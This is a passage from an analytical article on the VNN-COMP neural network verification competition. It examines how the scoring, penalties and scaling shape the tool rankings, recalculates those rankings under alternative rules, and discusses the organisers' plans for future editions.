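Because of the scaling, an instance is worth more in a small benchmark. Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, each worth 8.3 points to a tool that matches the best. An instance of safeNLP is worth 0.09 points. SafeNLP contains almost a third of all regular instances, so it would dominate the total score without the scaling.

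The penalty for a wrong answer varies even more between benchmarks. A tool that makes one mistake on safeNLP and solves everything else loses 1.5 points. On Cersyve, 11 correct answers and one mistake give 11 × 10 - 150 = -40 points, which the organisers count as 0, so the tool loses all 100 points. α,β-CROWN lost 17 points for its only wrong answer, which was on a benchmark of 60 instances. Without that error, it would have led vibecheck by about 93 points instead of 65.

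A few instances can also account for much of a lead. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances and vibecheck solved 22. The 14 extra instances gave α,β-CROWN 38.9 points, more than half of its final lead. All 36 were violations, so this part of the lead reflects how well α,β-CROWN searches for counterexamples, not the quality of its bounds.

The best tool's result on a benchmark also affects every other tool's score, because the organisers divide each result by the best one. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs cut α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5.

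Above all, the scaling rewards entering many benchmarks. Bright solved 2,048 instances in 11 benchmarks and came seventh, while NNV solved 1,991 in 19 and came fifth. On the 11 benchmarks that Bright entered, it outscored NNV on ten and tied on one, with a total of 1,000.5 points against 811. NNV got its other 339 points from eight benchmarks, which Bright skipped because it so far supports only two kinds of network. For someone who needs to verify a network of those kinds, Bright is probably the better choice despite its lower rank.

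Averaging scores over the benchmarks that a tool entered would encourage developers to enter only their best benchmarks. Bright would have 91 points per benchmark under this rule, and NNV 60. The number of benchmarks entered is also unclear. Ladner and colleagues count 13 regular benchmarks for CORA, but CORA's own description lists 17. Their count apparently leaves out four on which CORA solved nothing. CORA's average is 81 over 13 benchmarks and 62 over 17. For vibecheck they count 25, one more than the track contains.

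### The same results under other rules

The published tables contain enough detail to recalculate the ranking. The next table compares the official scores with two alternatives. The first removes only the penalties, so a wrong answer counts the same as a timeout. The second keeps the penalties but adds up the points without scaling them or raising negative totals to 0. Ranks among all 13 tools are in brackets.

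| Tool | Official score | Scaled, no penalties | Unscaled points |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 (1) | 2,361 (1) | 31,490 (1) |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 (2) | 2,268 (2) | 31,080 (2) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 (3) | 1,810 (4) | 26,790 (3) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 (4) | 1,860 (3) | 12,270 (10) |
| NNV | 1,149.5 (5) | 1,150 (5) | 19,910 (5) |
| CORA | 1,055.5 (6) | 1,068 (6) | 17,610 (6) |
| Bright | 1,000.5 (7) | 1,001 (7) | 20,480 (4) |
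| n2v | 984.5 (8) | 982 (8) | 16,770 (7) |

The top two keep their places under all three rules. NeuralSAT comes third, fourth or tenth depending on the rule, though its answers are the same. The official rules penalize it fairly lightly because they raise a negative total to 0, which limits the damage from safeNLP to one benchmark out of 24.

None of these rules is obviously right. A user who needs trustworthy proofs should want heavy penalties for false ones. But the competition deducts 150 points both for a false proof and for a slightly invalid counterexample to a property that is in fact violated, even though the false proof is much more dangerous. Separate penalties would be an easy improvement. The organisers could also deduct fewer points for an invalid counterexample when another tool has shown that the property is false.

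The 2025 results were similarly sensitive to the rules. Kaulen and colleagues published a second ranking that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. In that ranking, nnenum placed ahead of NNV, and SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 because the tolerance let other tools refute many more of its claims.

### Publishing results without a ranking

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify systems combining physical motion with digital control. It avoids most of these choices by publishing results for each benchmark without ranking the tools. Its participants include tools for neural network controllers, which CORA and NNV can also analyse.

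If VNN-COMP did the same, nobody would have to decide how many timeouts equal one wrong answer, and readers would lose little information. They could still see that α,β-CROWN and vibecheck tied on more than half of the benchmarks, and that Bright matched or beat NNV on every benchmark where both competed.

A ranking gives developers a reason to support many kinds of network, fix bugs before the deadline and let someone else run their tool. Without one, many readers would add up the results themselves, probably by counting solved instances, which would give safeNLP far too much weight. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ranking and publish it under several scoring rules, as the 2025 report did with its two tolerances.

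### What a place says about a tool and about a method

A high ranking in the competition is good evidence that a tool performs well, because the organisers ran the tool themselves, on hardware of known cost and problems from many groups, and rivals had a strong incentive to look for its errors. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck did well on almost every benchmark under every scoring rule, so they are worth trying early for a typical network.

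A competition result is evidence of how a tool performs when experts use it. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the vote on benchmarks for 29 May and the final tool scripts for 30 June, which gave developers a month to adapt their tools to the chosen networks.

A tool's place in the ranking is much weaker evidence about its method. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The top two tools, which come from separate teams, support this. But Bright uses the same family of methods and came seventh, mostly because it supports fewer networks. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024 and second in 2025 on the same type of machine, although its developers described the same basic method throughout. Changes in code, settings, benchmarks and rules can evidently move a tool by several places.

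The results would be much more useful for comparing methods if the many tools that use branch and bound reported how many subproblems they settled. If two tools had similar counts but very different times, the difference would probably come from their code or hardware. Very different counts would come from their bounds or splitting rules. The competition already collects an output file for every run, so adding the count would take little work.

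### The organisers' plans

Ladner and colleagues want to move entirely to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027. Their other ideas include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year, less tuning, a batch-processing mode and more rigorous checks of soundness. They may judge the tools against the right answer where it is known in advance. In the long term, they would like to require proofs that another program can check.

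All of these ideas except the new format appear in almost the same words in the 2025 report. The checks on counterexamples became much stricter in between, but the repetition suggests that the harder changes will take several years.

Using known answers should be the easiest change. The SAT ReLU benchmark already supplies 100 instances with known answers, so the organisers could detect a false proof there even if no rival tool contradicted it. A batch mode would probably let a tool start once and check many instances, so the start-up correction would matter less. Tracking progress is also fairly simple, since the organisers could rerun the previous year's winner, unchanged, on the new benchmarks. This would take at most 132 machine-hours for the regular track.

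Money limits how much the organisers can do. More tools now enter more benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues say it is expensive to run them all on Amazon's machines. They have published the evaluation platform so that developers can test on their own servers, and they note that this would also make it easier to leave Amazon. If the organisers leave, they will need a new definition of equal cost, because a university server has no hourly price. Outsiders can also use the platform to run the missing experiments, such as testing all the tools on one machine or giving α,β-CROWN the same settings on every benchmark.
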